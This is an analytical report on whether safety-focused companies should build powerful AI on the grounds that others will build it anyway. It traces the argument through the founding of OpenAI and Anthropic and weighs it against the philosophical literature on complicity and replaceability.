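# If Others Will Build Powerful AI Anyway, Should Careful Developers Build It?

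## The argument, its premises and its history

The founders of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could be catastrophic. They usually justify building it by arguing that others will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if some of the builders are careful. Versions of this argument date back to at least 2015. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, were founded on it. Its critics think it has made the danger worse.

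Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the best-known proponent of this argument. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, which it also uses in training. There Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that Anthropic's position is peculiar, because it develops AI while believing that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to people who care less about safety.

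A developer can consistently believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that it would be more dangerous without their involvement. Whether building it is a good bet depends on several claims that people tend to conflate.

In this report, powerful AI means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the world's most capable. A careful developer is a frontier developer that says it gives unusual weight to safety, whether or not its efforts succeed. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. This is hard because developers train a model rather than write out its behaviour line by line, so it can acquire tendencies that nobody chose. An AI race is competition in which each developer's progress pushes the others to move faster, which may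 reduce the work they put into alignment.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Inevitability: someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not any one careful developer takes part.
2. Difference: the danger depends on who builds it, and a careful developer's system is less dangerous.
3. Influence: being at the frontier lets a careful developer lower the risk from other developers' systems.
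4. Cost: the harm done by taking part is smaller than the good claimed under difference and influence.
5. Permissibility: taking part is not wrong for reasons that hold whatever its effects.
6. Conclusion: a careful developer may therefore build powerful AI and, on stronger versions, should.

The inevitability premise determines the counterfactual, which is what would happen if a careful developer stayed out. If powerful AI would arrive anyway, the developer only has to show that its system is better than somebody else's. This is much easier than showing that its system is better than no powerful AI at all, which it would have to do if staying out would prevent powerful AI. That is why the premise comes first in nearly every statement of the argument.

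But the difference premise supports the argument less than it seems to. It would be enough on its own if there were room for only one developer, because a careful one would then displace a careless one. With several frontier developers, a careful newcomer mostly adds another system instead of replacing a careless one, and making Claude safe does not by itself make a rival's model safe. So the more frontier developers there are, the more the argument depends on the influence premise, whether that influence comes through published research, evidence that persuades governments, or what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which good practice by one company pushes others to match it.

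The cost premise depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose it arrives either way, but two years sooner with one more strong competitor in the field. The inevitability premise is still true, but the world has lost two years in which to work on alignment. The cost premise also covers the careful developer's own accidents, and the talent and money it draws into the field. Someone could accept every estimate of harm and benefit and still object that building powerful AI is impermissible, for instance on the grounds that no company may expose the public to a grave risk without its consent.

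The "calculated bet" passage covers this list fairly thinly. Inevitability appears only as an "if", and difference appears in the contrast with developers less focused on safety. Influence comes shortly after, where Askell and colleagues write that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and have more effect on policy and industry norms. The word "bet" is the only reference to cost, with no estimate of the stake or the odds, and the passage gives no argument for permissibility. A short statement of purpose need not argue for everything it assumes, but readers who find it persuasive have supplied some of the premises themselves.

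### Four different conclusions

People also disagree about what the argument is supposed to prove. Four conclusions are in circulation, listed here by how much each demands:

- Taking part is permissible.
- A careful developer should be at the frontier.
- A careful developer should lead, with the most capable models of all.
- A careful developer should not pause alone, that is, stop or delay while others continue.

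Support for one of these claims is not support for the next, since many things are permissible that nobody has good reason to do. The five premises compare taking part with staying out. To show that careful people *should* work at the frontier, one has to compare that work with the best other use of the same people and money, such as safety research in universities, work inside a regulator, or a campaign for binding limits on everyone. A company could do more good than harm and still be a worse choice than any of those.

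A reason to be at the frontier is not necessarily a reason to lead. If safety researchers need access to very capable models, a close second place gives them that access. Anthropic once acted on roughly this view. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before any public release. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By July 2026, however, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had called Anthropic "currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Anyone arguing for leading has to show that the leader gains something a close follower lacks, such as spare time or the power to set norms, and that setting the pace does not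 make other developers speed up.

Whether a careful developer should pause alone is a separate question, and the case against doing so can conflict with the case for leading. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead, and being able to do that is one of the better reasons for wanting a lead. The case against a lone pause must show that, at a particular moment, rivals would use the delay and the influence lost would outweigh the safety gained. That depends on the size of the lead, the length of the pause and how dangerous the next model looks. A company could therefore reasonably oppose a lone pause one year and favour it the next without changing its view of whether it should exist.

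Whether a careful developer may build powerful AI is a separate question from whether it should train a larger model now. Showing that quitting would achieve nothing bears only on the first question, so defenders are mistaken if they use it to justify training a larger model. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that a careful developer shouldn't build models more capable than any before and conclude that it should shut down.

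### OpenAI, founded against Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied that evening that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record.

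Altman's email contains two of the five premises. He asserts inevitability without arguing for it, and he asserts difference by naming Google as the wrong builder. He doesn't explain how the new group would make Google's own systems safer, or what harm a second well-funded contender might do. Yet his conclusion is one of the strong ones, because he wanted someone other than Google to be *first*. He did not think the danger was small. In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015), Galef relayed a remark Altman made in an interview at about this time, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, though in the same interview Altman suggested that the American president spend $100 billion on AI safety research.

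Judging by the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the founders thought Google was the wrong company to build powerful AI mainly because they worried about concentrated power. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", the distributed future that seemed safest to him. He added that safety should be a first-class requirement, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's fear was more personal, and in February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if a group with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

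The public version was milder. OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. It said that human-level AI was hard to predict, and that when it came into reach the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest. The announcement did not mention Google as a danger, but Fortune (2015) inferred the same day that the founders were uneasy about how much AI research took place inside commercial firms.

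Critics attacked the plan within a week. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) likened it to breaking a monopoly on nuclear weapons by sending building instructions to every household. A correspondent passed the essay to Musk, and on 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk and the others that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should share the benefits, but that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Sharing the benefits is a real aim, so the exchange doesn't prove bad faith. But open publication was a large part of what publicly set OpenAI apart from Google, and three weeks after the launch its founders privately expected to give some of it up.

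Competition with DeepMind also shaped OpenAI from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. By the next day, OpenAI had raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Musk wrote in February that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

By September 2017 the founders were applying the argument to each other. Musk was negotiating for control of a planned company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this report calls powerful AI). They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if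 he chose. Musk ended the discussions within minutes.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter supplied the influence premise that Altman's email had lacked. It said OpenAI had to be on "the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. The argument needs this premise to get from "permissible" to "should be at the frontier", and the Charter asserts it in a single sentence. OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

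The promise follows from the difference premise. If what matters is that somebody careful builds powerful AI, a careful developer has no reason to race another one. The promise's weakness is that OpenAI reserved the right to judge which rivals were careful enough, and left the details to later agreements. Altman makes no such promise in *Our principles* (2026). He expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, and he doesn't specify what would trigger it.

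### Anthropic, founded against OpenAI

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI to co-found the company in 2021, according to *Caps out, knives out*, an article on the feuds between AI companies. The people who left with him had contributed to AI's rapid progress. By Anthropic's own account, several members of its founding team had worked out the scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably with more computation and data, and the same team had led the training of the language model GPT-3.

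In a July 2026 interview, Musk said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). Two months earlier, a judge had dismissed Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI because he had filed it too late, so he is not a neutral witness to Altman's character. *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's main early statement of its purpose, does not discuss the split.

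In March 2023, Anthropic made a case there for frontier research that relies far more on influence than Altman's email had. It argued that its most serious safety concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that another model gives based on written principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence will have to come from large models. It added that renting access to another company's model is not enough, because work on a model's internals and training requires developing it in-house.

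These are good reasons for somebody who cares about safety to have a large model, but not specifically for a company to sell one. They would all apply to a government laboratory with enough computing power.

Inevitability has a less prominent role in the essay, as a forecast. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer slower progress, with the transition spread over centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated rather than those it hoped for. But Anthropic was about to become part of what it was forecasting, and a company that trains frontier models has to count its own contribution.

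Anthropic acknowledged that safety research requiring large models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and described its practices rather than estimating the risks. It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain thresholds only if safety standards could be met. This idea became its Responsible Scaling Policy that September.

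In the essay, Anthropic also considered a pessimistic scenario in which no one can make very advanced AI safe. Its job would then be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of such systems. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, it might seek a halt to AI progress while safety research caught up. These plans are in tension with the premise that others will build powerful AI whatever anyone does, because a warning could work only if that outcome were not inevitable. The two can be reconciled if only evidence from the frontier would change enough minds, and Anthropic seems to have had something like that in mind. But then the premise holds only until the evidence arrives, and a great deal depends on Anthropic recognising that evidence and being willing to act against its own business interests.

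The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes headed *Anthropic*, found the essay "awfully unpersuasive" for similar reasons. He objected that it does not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it does not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The first objection applies to the difference and cost premises, and the second to the influence premise. On both points, the essay mostly states an intention without giving a mechanism.

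By 2026 Anthropic was describing its bet in less comfortable terms. Discussing Claude's possible moral status in Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain. They accept that competition, lack of time and immature science affect how the company treats both Claude and the world, but they take full responsibility regardless. They acknowledge that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with the strategy.

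The argument was always about the best choice in a bad situation, so this admission does not refute it. It does raise the question of who makes the situation bad. Askell and colleagues list competition as part of a "non-ideal environment" in which Anthropic has to operate, but Anthropic is also part of that environment for OpenAI and Google. The constitution also says that commercial success is central to the company's mission, so the commercial pressure that a wiser civilization would reduce is both part of the plan and an obstacle to it.

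### The same argument, used again

OpenAI's founders used the argument against Google, and Anthropic's founders then used it against a field in which OpenAI was the company they knew best. Musk returned to it in 2023. In March he signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development, and less than six months later he launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023). Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy, in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (2023), presented that shared fear as the reason they were racing each other. The pattern fits Google, the earliest of these companies, least well. Google did not start working on AI because of this argument, although founders of DeepMind, which it bought in 2014, had been thinking about how to make general AI safe before they had a company.

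This history makes the difference premise harder to hold with confidence, because the people who relied on it kept concluding that the last careful developer was not careful enough. It does not show that the argument is wrong, since each founder may have been right about the company before. OpenAI in 2015 was a nonprofit with a stated duty to humanity and founders who feared extinction, but within six years some of its senior researchers had left to start a safer alternative. Axios, in *The death of AI idealism* (2026), judged that the founding principles of both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving way to "an arms race for market share". Anyone who trusts a developer because of its founding intentions needs to explain why those intentions will last longer this time.

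Musk said in a 2026 interview that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had sped up the race he meant to restrain. This is one participant's interpretation of his own past, and it doesn't measure how much the race sped up. The effect on the inevitability premise is easier to see. In 2015, the "others" who would build it anyway were mainly Google. By 2021 they included OpenAI, and when Musk launched xAI they included Anthropic too. Each new founder could point to more companies that would go ahead regardless, partly because earlier founders had acted on the same reasoning.

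## Is "someone else will do it" a good moral reason?

Philosophers argued over the permissibility premise decades before anyone used it to defend an AI company. One of the best-known examples comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory's work will continue without him, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would work much harder at it. He admits that he wants George there partly because this rival alarms him.

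The older chemist relies on inevitability and difference, the same two premises that Altman used against Google in 2015. He does not claim that George could make anyone else's weapons safer, so the case is a useful test of those two premises without the influence premise. If George would be wrong to take the job, then it can be wrong to do something harmful even when someone worse would do it otherwise.

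A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, will tell George to accept. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Under this doctrine, if George refuses and the rival develops deadlier weapons than George would have, George is responsible for the difference.

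Williams objects that this ignores the difference between George's projects and his rival's. The rival would act on his own intentions, and George's refusal would only give him the opportunity. George has commitments too, and some of them are central to his life. The utilitarian asks him to treat his opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, and to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. He does not mean that George would feel guilty. A utilitarian who was sure of the calculation would have to regard that guilt as irrational and give it little weight.

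But Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the chance to shoot one captive. If he does, the other nineteen go free, and if he declines, the soldiers kill all twenty. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious. He leaves open why the distinction between one's own projects and other people's matters less here than in George's case. One possibility he raises is that the people at risk are real and standing in front of Jim.

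Like George, a careful developer would be taking up a line of work, and its victims are hypothetical. As in Jim's case, lives are at stake, but there are far more of them, and it is hard to believe that anybody's integrity outweighs a real reduction in the risk to them all. Williams's objection also has less force against a founder whose deepest commitment is to preventing an AI catastrophe, because such a founder can build AI out of conviction, even if they are wrong about the consequences. The objection applies much better to an engineer who believes that nobody should build powerful AI but takes a job building it because somebody else would have taken the job anyway.

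Williams also warns that examples like his leave out how the person came to face the choice. Jim reached the square by accident, on a botanical expedition. Anthropic's founders helped build OpenAI, and Musk co-founded it, before they started companies that compete with it. Unlike Jim, someone who helped create an emergency can't claim to be a bystander, though they may still be right about the best way out.

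### The scientist's excuse

Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discussed a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons, but does the research because someone else would otherwise do it. Glover points out that a hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber could give the same excuse, since somebody else would always be willing to take the job. Yet he finds the excuse hard to refute, especially for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences.

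Glover asks whether an act really makes no difference. Some harms look like nothing only because they are spread over many people. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold, since one vote either changes the winner or has no effect on the result. There is no such threshold in a power shortage, where running one heater might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice that, but each additional heater makes the blackout longer.

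To show why such harms count, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit, but the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

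The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose that a hundred decisions by AI companies, such as product launches and funding rounds, each bring powerful AI forward by four days. No single decision seems worth refusing, but together they remove more than a year in which people could have worked on alignment. A company can't dismiss its contribution just because it is small. However, the bandit example doesn't settle whether it matters that someone else would do the same thing, since nobody else would have stolen each bean if the bandit hadn't.

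Some people who care about consequences reject Glover's fractions. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) objects that one person's share of a group's harm doesn't show what would have happened without that person. He thinks individual acts in these cases do make a difference, and that this is why they are wrong. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Kagan credits with shaping his view of the problem, considered another solution, in which a group can have duties of its own. AI developers might together have a duty not to race even if none of them would achieve anything by stopping alone. Kagan notes that it is unclear what one member of the group should do about such a duty.

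Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up other research that might have been useful. Taking it also makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he slightly weakens the reputation of weapons work and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he'll have to deceive his employer every day and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere in his life.

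Some of these effects grow with a person's fame. Glover says it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke ranks, while most people attract no such interest. Williams sets aside the effect of George's example on other people partly because George is not a public figure. But the founders of a frontier developer are public figures, and when well-known safety researchers start an AI company, other people may conclude that building powerful AI is acceptable, or that nobody serious thinks it can be stopped.

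Glover uses the term "spiral" for a side effect that feeds on itself. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and then more people sell. One seller hardly matters, but each adds to a process that can end in collapse. Nobody can predict where the process will start or how fast it will go. An AI race could work this way if each new competitor prompts the others to raise more money and move faster.

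Even so, Glover does not think side effects always defeat the excuse. He describes a scientist with a large family, no influence over his colleagues and hardly any chance of other work. If someone else is certain to take the weapons job, it may be better on balance for the scientist to take it, and Glover accepts that conclusion. He rejects the alternative principle, which he names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that I may let evil come into the world so long as it doesn't come through me. Someone who follows this principle avoids doing evil personally, but other people will probably be worse off as a result.

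The excuse that someone else will do it works only when a replacement is certain and would do the same harm, and when the side effects are either small or good. The side effects of founding Anthropic are clearly not small, so they would have to be good, as the influence premise claims they are.

Glover also considers the worry that his view would do harm if everyone believed it, because most people don't weigh consequences carefully and tend to favour themselves. He replies that a moral view can be correct even if it is sometimes best to act on it in secret. This reply is little help to a company that publishes its reasoning and trains its model on it.

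### What replaceability means

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. William MacAskill's philosophy paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the example of a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person would have taken it and saved nine. Sophie's difference to the world is therefore one life a week, and the difference a person makes by doing harm can be calculated the same way.

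Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the Simple Analysis and argues that it stops too soon. Whoever takes your place leaves another post, which somebody else may fill, and so on. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect. The difference you make is the sum of the changes along the whole chain.

Some invented numbers for George show how much this can matter. Suppose the weapons job does 8 units of harm a year if George has it and 10 if his rival does, and that the rival already does 10 units of harm a year at a second weapons laboratory. The rival will stay there if George accepts the job, but if George refuses, the rival will take it and leave his old post open.

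| What happens to the rival's old post if he moves | Total harm if George accepts | Total harm if George refuses | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count (Simple Analysis) | 8 | 10 | 2 units less |
| A third chemist takes it and does 9 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 1 unit less |
| Nobody takes it | 8 + 10 = 18 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 units more |

In the last row, George does the job less harmfully than his rival would have, as the older chemist hoped, but his accepting it still makes the world worse because two people work on weapons instead of one. The result is worse still if he would have done good in another job.

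Skilled jobs sometimes go unfilled when someone turns them down. MacAskill and Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, and one of its early ideas was replaceability, the idea that if you don't take a job, someone else will. By 2015, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, the charity was giving the idea less weight, partly because employers often have no suitable substitute for someone who turns down a skilled job. It also warned against using the idea to ignore the direct harm that a job does. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that many firms do not hire to fill a quota, so if you refuse a job at one of them, it has one fewer employee. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he describes as hiring every qualified person it can find.

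Frontier developers seem to hire more like Jane Street, which takes every candidate who is good enough, than like a laboratory with one vacancy. OpenAI had to raise its founding researchers' pay because DeepMind was bidding for them, which would not have been necessary if equally good candidates had been waiting. Talented AI researchers who say that someone else would do their job are probably overestimating how replaceable they are.

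Replacement is even harder to trace for a whole company, because no identical company would take its place. If Anthropic had never existed, its staff would have taken jobs at rivals, universities and other organizations, and its investors and customers would have gone elsewhere too. Whether powerful AI would still have arrived at the same time depends on the combined effect of all these changes.

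### Changing nothing and improving matters

Glover's scientist says that his act changes nothing, which requires only that a replacement would do as much harm as he does. A careful developer makes a stronger claim, that its act improves matters, so it has to show that the world is better with its involvement than without it, and by enough to justify the risk.

Let *H* be the harm a developer does by taking part and *G* the good. Let *p* be the probability that somebody else takes its place if it stays out, and let *R* and *S* be the harm and the good that this replacement would do. Leaving aside the rest of Todd's chain, the net effect of taking part is:

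(*G* − *pS*) − (*H* − *pR*)

The second bracket is the harm the developer adds. If a replacement is certain and would be just as harmful, this bracket is zero, which is the scientist's excuse. But replaceability also reduces the first bracket. If the replacement would have published the same safety research and supported the same regulation, the developer has added no good either. A developer that nobody would replace is responsible for all of its good and all of its harm.

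A developer therefore can't claim that a replacement would have done the same harm but less good, unless it can explain why. One possible explanation is that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models more capable and weaker ones to publish safety research, so a replacement might match a careful developer on capabilities alone. The moral case then depends entirely on how the developer differs from its replacement. Evidence that a rival would have released a similar model three months later reduces the harm attributable to the developer, but it doesn't show that the developer did any good.

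### Doing a harmful job less harmfully

MacAskill uses the stronger claim to defend taking some harmful jobs. He focuses on people who take lucrative jobs to donate the money, but part of his argument does not depend on donations. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Because she cares about emissions, she might cause fewer of them than whoever would otherwise have had the job. In that case, everyone threatened by climate change is slightly better off and nobody is worse off. MacAskill argues that if the people most at risk understood this, they would ask her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, whose victim would have died anyway.

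Other cases are harder because the replacement would have harmed different people. MacAskill describes a financial trader whose speculation makes wheat prices less stable and so hurts the global poor. If she avoids the most damaging trades, she does less total harm than her replacement would, but some people suffer who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill thinks this can be right if she doesn't intend the harm, just as it can be right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, he thinks the benefits have to greatly outweigh the harm, because causing a harm is commonly thought to be more wrong than bringing about an equal benefit is right.

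A careful developer is closer to the trader than to Sophie. It doesn't intend a catastrophe, but if its model caused one, the victims might have been safe if it had stayed out of the field. To use MacAskill's argument, it has to show that its participation lowers the total risk or that the other benefits are very large.

MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill challenges anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation to explain why Schindler acted well. The example does seem to refute a blanket ban. But Schindler reduced harm by producing less, while a careful developer at the frontier is trying to build models as capable as anyone's and can't stay there if it deliberately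 does the job badly. Anthropic came closest to Schindler's method in 2022, when it held back the first Claude. Otherwise, it can prevent harm only through how it builds and uses its models.

MacAskill grants that Williams's point about integrity may be right in George's case, but argues that many people are not in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the work. Others have one that rests on a mistake, like a climate campaigner who refuses to work for oil companies even when a job at one would do more for the climate. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. A founder who fears AI could defend building it in a similar way.

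MacAskill defends some harmful careers, but not working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He accepts that people in lucrative jobs may absorb their colleagues' values, forget why they took the job and stay in it. He suggests that they publicly announce their intentions or even bind themselves with a legal deed.

MacAskill (2017) later took a more cautious line, concluding in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that people should almost never take work that does serious harm directly, even when it looks beneficial on balance. One question in the article, published by 80,000 Hours, is whether to work at a laboratory developing dangerous biotechnology so that you can blow the whistle if necessary. Some safety researchers hope to do something uncomfortably similar at AI companies. People who want a job are poor judges of whether its benefits outweigh its harms, which is a good reason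 for a strong presumption against taking harmful jobs.

### Complicity and consent

Some objections would stand even if a careful developer lowered the total risk. One is that people who build a dangerous system are complicit in the harm it causes, in a way that people who merely failed to stop it are not. Another is that, if powerful AI could kill everyone, a company that builds it exposes billions of people to a risk of death without their consent.

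Critics of the frontier developers combine these objections in a comparison with murder. They argue that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you can't justify trying to kill him yourself by saying that your method is a little less likely to succeed. Bob could still object, even if another killer would be worse. These critics add that people need firm moral rules because they are bad at calculating consequences, so a gamble with everyone's life is a bad time to make an exception. Some also compare a careful developer to a general who insists that war is inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting it.

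Defenders reply that the comparison leaves out the influence premise, the claim that a careful developer's research, example and support for regulation will make other people's systems less dangerous. The killer does nothing to stop the other killers. Defenders also point out that Bob lives if everyone leaves him alone, whereas one company's withdrawal would not make its rivals withdraw. Critics answer that one killer's withdrawal would not stop the other killers either, and that this has never been an excuse for murder.

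The defenders are right that the murder comparison omits most of their case. Jim's case is a fairer comparison, because he saves nineteen people by killing one. But Jim knows what will happen whether or not he accepts the offer, while a careful developer is guessing. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people a developer puts at risk have never had the chance to ask it to build anything.

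MacAskill's point about what well-informed people would want could partly fill this gap. If a careful developer really lowers everyone's risk of death, each person has a selfish reason to want it in the field. But the developer is the one judging whether it lowers the risk, and it makes money if the answer is yes, so its assumption that other people would consent should not count for much.

But staying out would not give the public any more say, because if rivals go ahead, everyone still bears a risk they did not accept. The consent objection is therefore a better argument for binding rules on every developer than for one developer's withdrawal. A company that takes the objection seriously and keeps building should at least tell the public how large it thinks the risk is and support laws that would let the public refuse that risk. Its defence is very weak if it says rivals leave it no choice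 while it lobbies against rules that would restrain them.

### Joining a company that may do more harm than good

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains the decision, speaking only for himself. Although he was about to become an interested party, he concedes a good deal to the critics. He thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that the technology that companies such as Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

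Carlsmith still judges that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. He argues that frontier companies can do some valuable things that others can't, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he distrusts any account in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He prefers the AI industry with Anthropic to the one he imagines without it, but notes that the comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is Todd's point about chains applied to a whole company.

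However, Carlsmith's decision does not depend on that judgement. He thinks a person can be right to work at an institution that does more harm than good, if that person's own work does good. He presumes against it, because a new employee normally strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but the particular job can outweigh this. The case is easier to make for a researcher who publishes ways to detect dangerous behaviour in models than for an engineer who makes the next model more capable.

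Carlsmith recognises that good consequences may not be enough to make the work permissible, but he does not try to settle whether they are. He reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and says that if this intuition is reliable, an institution's harmfulness is not by itself a sufficient objection to working there. His answer is candid, but it gives a critic with the opposite intuition no reason to give it up.

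One reader commented on the essay that Carlsmith had missed the obvious option of opposing the companies by working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had discussed working outside the companies to restrain AI. He thought efforts at restraint were extremely important, but doubted that people could always pursue them better from outside, since a company can provide credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He did not explain in detail how he compared the job with his other options.

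Carlsmith is stricter about the decision to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He does not think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He suggests that even a wholly selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to improve. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it now is that someone else may build it instead. He adds that people can misuse this justification, for example when they just want to take part.

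If Carlsmith is right, any permission to build superintelligence now would lapse if governments could reliably stop everyone from building it, however careful a particular developer was. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, even after considering whether its choice might be linked to its rivals' choices. But he thinks it should be ready to join an effort to stop everyone, and that it may at some point need to leave the race by itself and turn to advocacy and public alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum.

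## Would powerful AI be built without the careful developers?

Carlsmith thinks the only viable excuse for building superintelligence now is that someone else may build it instead. Most defences of careful developers depend on some version of that belief about other people. But "powerful AI is coming regardless" can mean at least three things:

- The eventual claim: someone will build powerful AI at some time.
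- The timing claim: it would arrive about as soon if any one careful developer stayed out.
- The joint-action claim: nothing that companies or governments could feasibly do together would stop or delay it.

The eventual claim is the easiest to defend, but it gives a careful developer little support, because it could be true even if the developer brought powerful AI forward by many years. The developer needs the timing claim to argue that joining the field brings powerful AI forward only slightly, and the joint-action claim to argue that it would be pointless to campaign for limits on everyone instead.

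By late 2026 the eventual claim had strong support. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much. Yet the group rejects the joint-action claim. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040.

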